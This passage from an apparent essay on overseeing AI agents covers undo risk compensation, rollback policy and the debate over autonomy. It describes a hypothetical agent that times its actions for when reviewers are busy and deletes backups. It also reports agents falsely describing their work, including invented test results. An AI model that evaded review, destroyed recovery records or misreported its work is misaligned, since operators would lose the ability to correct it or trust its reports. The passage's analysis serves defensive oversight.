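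Having an undo may also lead operators to take more risks. In the earlier example, errors cost an average of $50 per irreversible action. An undo with a *u* of 1% lowers that average to $0.75. If the operator then gives the agent ten times as many of these actions, she expects to lose $7.50 where she used to lose $50. But if *u* is really 10%, her expected loss is $52.50. She gets ten times as much work done, so the change may still be worthwhile, but it hasn't improved safety as she expected.

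We don't yet know how often operators behave this way. The tests of YoloFS couldn't show it because a program, not a person, answered the permission prompts. An experiment would have to give only some users an undo button, then compare what the two groups let their agents do. The calculation suggests that an undo that works as well as its users believe would still be worth having even if they took a good deal more risk. An unreliable undo that everybody trusts is much more dangerous.

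### Agents that work against their operators

All of this assumes that errors are accidents. An agent pursuing a goal its operators rejected might deliberately favour actions that reviewers were likely to miss and that nobody could reverse. For example, it might wait until the reviewer was busy, then delete the backup needed to undo its actions. An operator who had estimated *q* and *u* from accidental errors would then be too optimistic about both.

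*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an agent could come to have such a goal without anyone intending it. With *goal misspecification*, the stated goal has several readings, and the agent pursues one that its designers didn't mean. With *goal misgeneralization*, the agent learns a goal other than the intended one that happens to produce the right behaviour in training and tests, and the difference shows only in use. Misgeneralization also makes a clean record weaker evidence, because an agent with the wrong goal would have behaved well during that period too.

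Recovery from deliberate misconduct requires logs and backups that the agent can't alter. YoloFS protects files this way by letting only the user commit changes, alter the access rules or approve a request. But Git normally keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder that an agent with access to the project can delete. The records should also come from the systems the agent uses, not from the agent's own account. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent gave a false account, for example by inventing test results, in 11% of the reports where its reaction was known. These cases don't show that any agent meant to deceive, but an operator who believed such an account would have had no reason to start a rollback.

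Someone also has to decide to use the backups. A rollback discards good work along with the bad, and it may interrupt a service that customers pay for. If the evidence of misconduct is ambiguous, a manager has good reason to wait. Companies can make the decision easier by settling in advance who may order a rollback and what evidence is enough. They also have to recognise the misconduct as their own agent's work. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face.

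Restoring the data doesn't change the agent. After an accident, an operator can fix the cause, such as an access token with too many permissions, and put the same agent back to work. But if the agent was pursuing a goal the operator rejects, it still has that goal after the rollback, and so does every copy of the model. She would have to withdraw the model, and if she didn't know when the misconduct began, she wouldn't know which backup to trust.

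### Whether agents should act alone

Bengio and colleagues conclude from such risks that developers should focus on systems that don't act. They propose a *Scientist AI*, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. This resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, but they also want to use it to supervise agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various kinds of harm, and the system would block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had set. This is a prior check in which *q* comes from a machine, which wouldn't get tired.

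Bengio and colleagues put the check first because a loss of human control might be irreversible. They can't say how likely this is, so the review formula has no reliable *p*, and *L* could include human extinction. They invoke the *precautionary principle*, which calls for caution when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. The argument is convincing for actions that could contribute to such a catastrophe, but it is little help in deciding whether an agent should ask before it edits a spreadsheet. The Scientist AI was also only a research plan in 2025. To be useful as a supervisor, it would have to predict the harm from an action well enough, and Patil and colleagues wanted to avoid that judgment by looking at results.

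Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object to a narrower class of systems. They rank AI systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tool to use and, higher still, whether to take another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up control, partly because a mistake at one step affects later ones. They prefer *semi-autonomous* systems, which keep some human control.

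How much Mitchell and colleagues' position would rule out depends on what counts as a fully autonomous agent. They define it as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a well-configured sandbox doesn't fit that description, but it does write and run new code, which puts it at the top of their scale. If sandboxed agents don't count as fully autonomous, the position is compatible with most of the containment measures in use, and the disagreement is over unconfined agents.

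Mitchell and colleagues base their case on a review of products and earlier research, organised by the values at stake, such as safety and privacy. They show how more autonomy could increase each risk but don't measure by how much. They also recognise benefits, such as an agent that helps a blind person use a busy staircase. Keeping a human in control offers little protection if that person approves 86% of plainly dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. Mitchell and colleagues do say that the risk depends on how the human is involved, and the experiment on approval fatigue is most useful on this point.

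Anthropic argued in its February study that people don't need to approve every action if they are "in a position to intervene when it matters". It advised governments not to require approval of each step, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its main evidence is that experienced users auto-approve more actions but also interrupt more often. Claude Code also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

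An interruption doesn't necessarily prevent harm. People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that software work is unusually easy to supervise, because users can test the software before they release it. A lawyer or doctor may need as much expertise to check an agent's work as to do it.

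Being able to intervene is enough only if a person can do so before the harm becomes permanent. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds. A user who notices a bad edit a minute later can reverse it, but the deletion at PocketOS took a single request. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally takes this limit into account.

In 2025 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society organisations, offered a way to combine these positions. It proposed putting more effort into detecting an agent's failures when the stakes are higher or the agent's actions are harder to reverse. A shop could check a sample of its agent's product descriptions once a week, watch refunds as they happen, and hold every account deletion until a person has reviewed it. The review formula leads to much the same arrangement. Both depend on someone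 correctly judging in advance which actions are reversible, and Sufi's ratings matched his own registry for only about half of the tools he reviewed.
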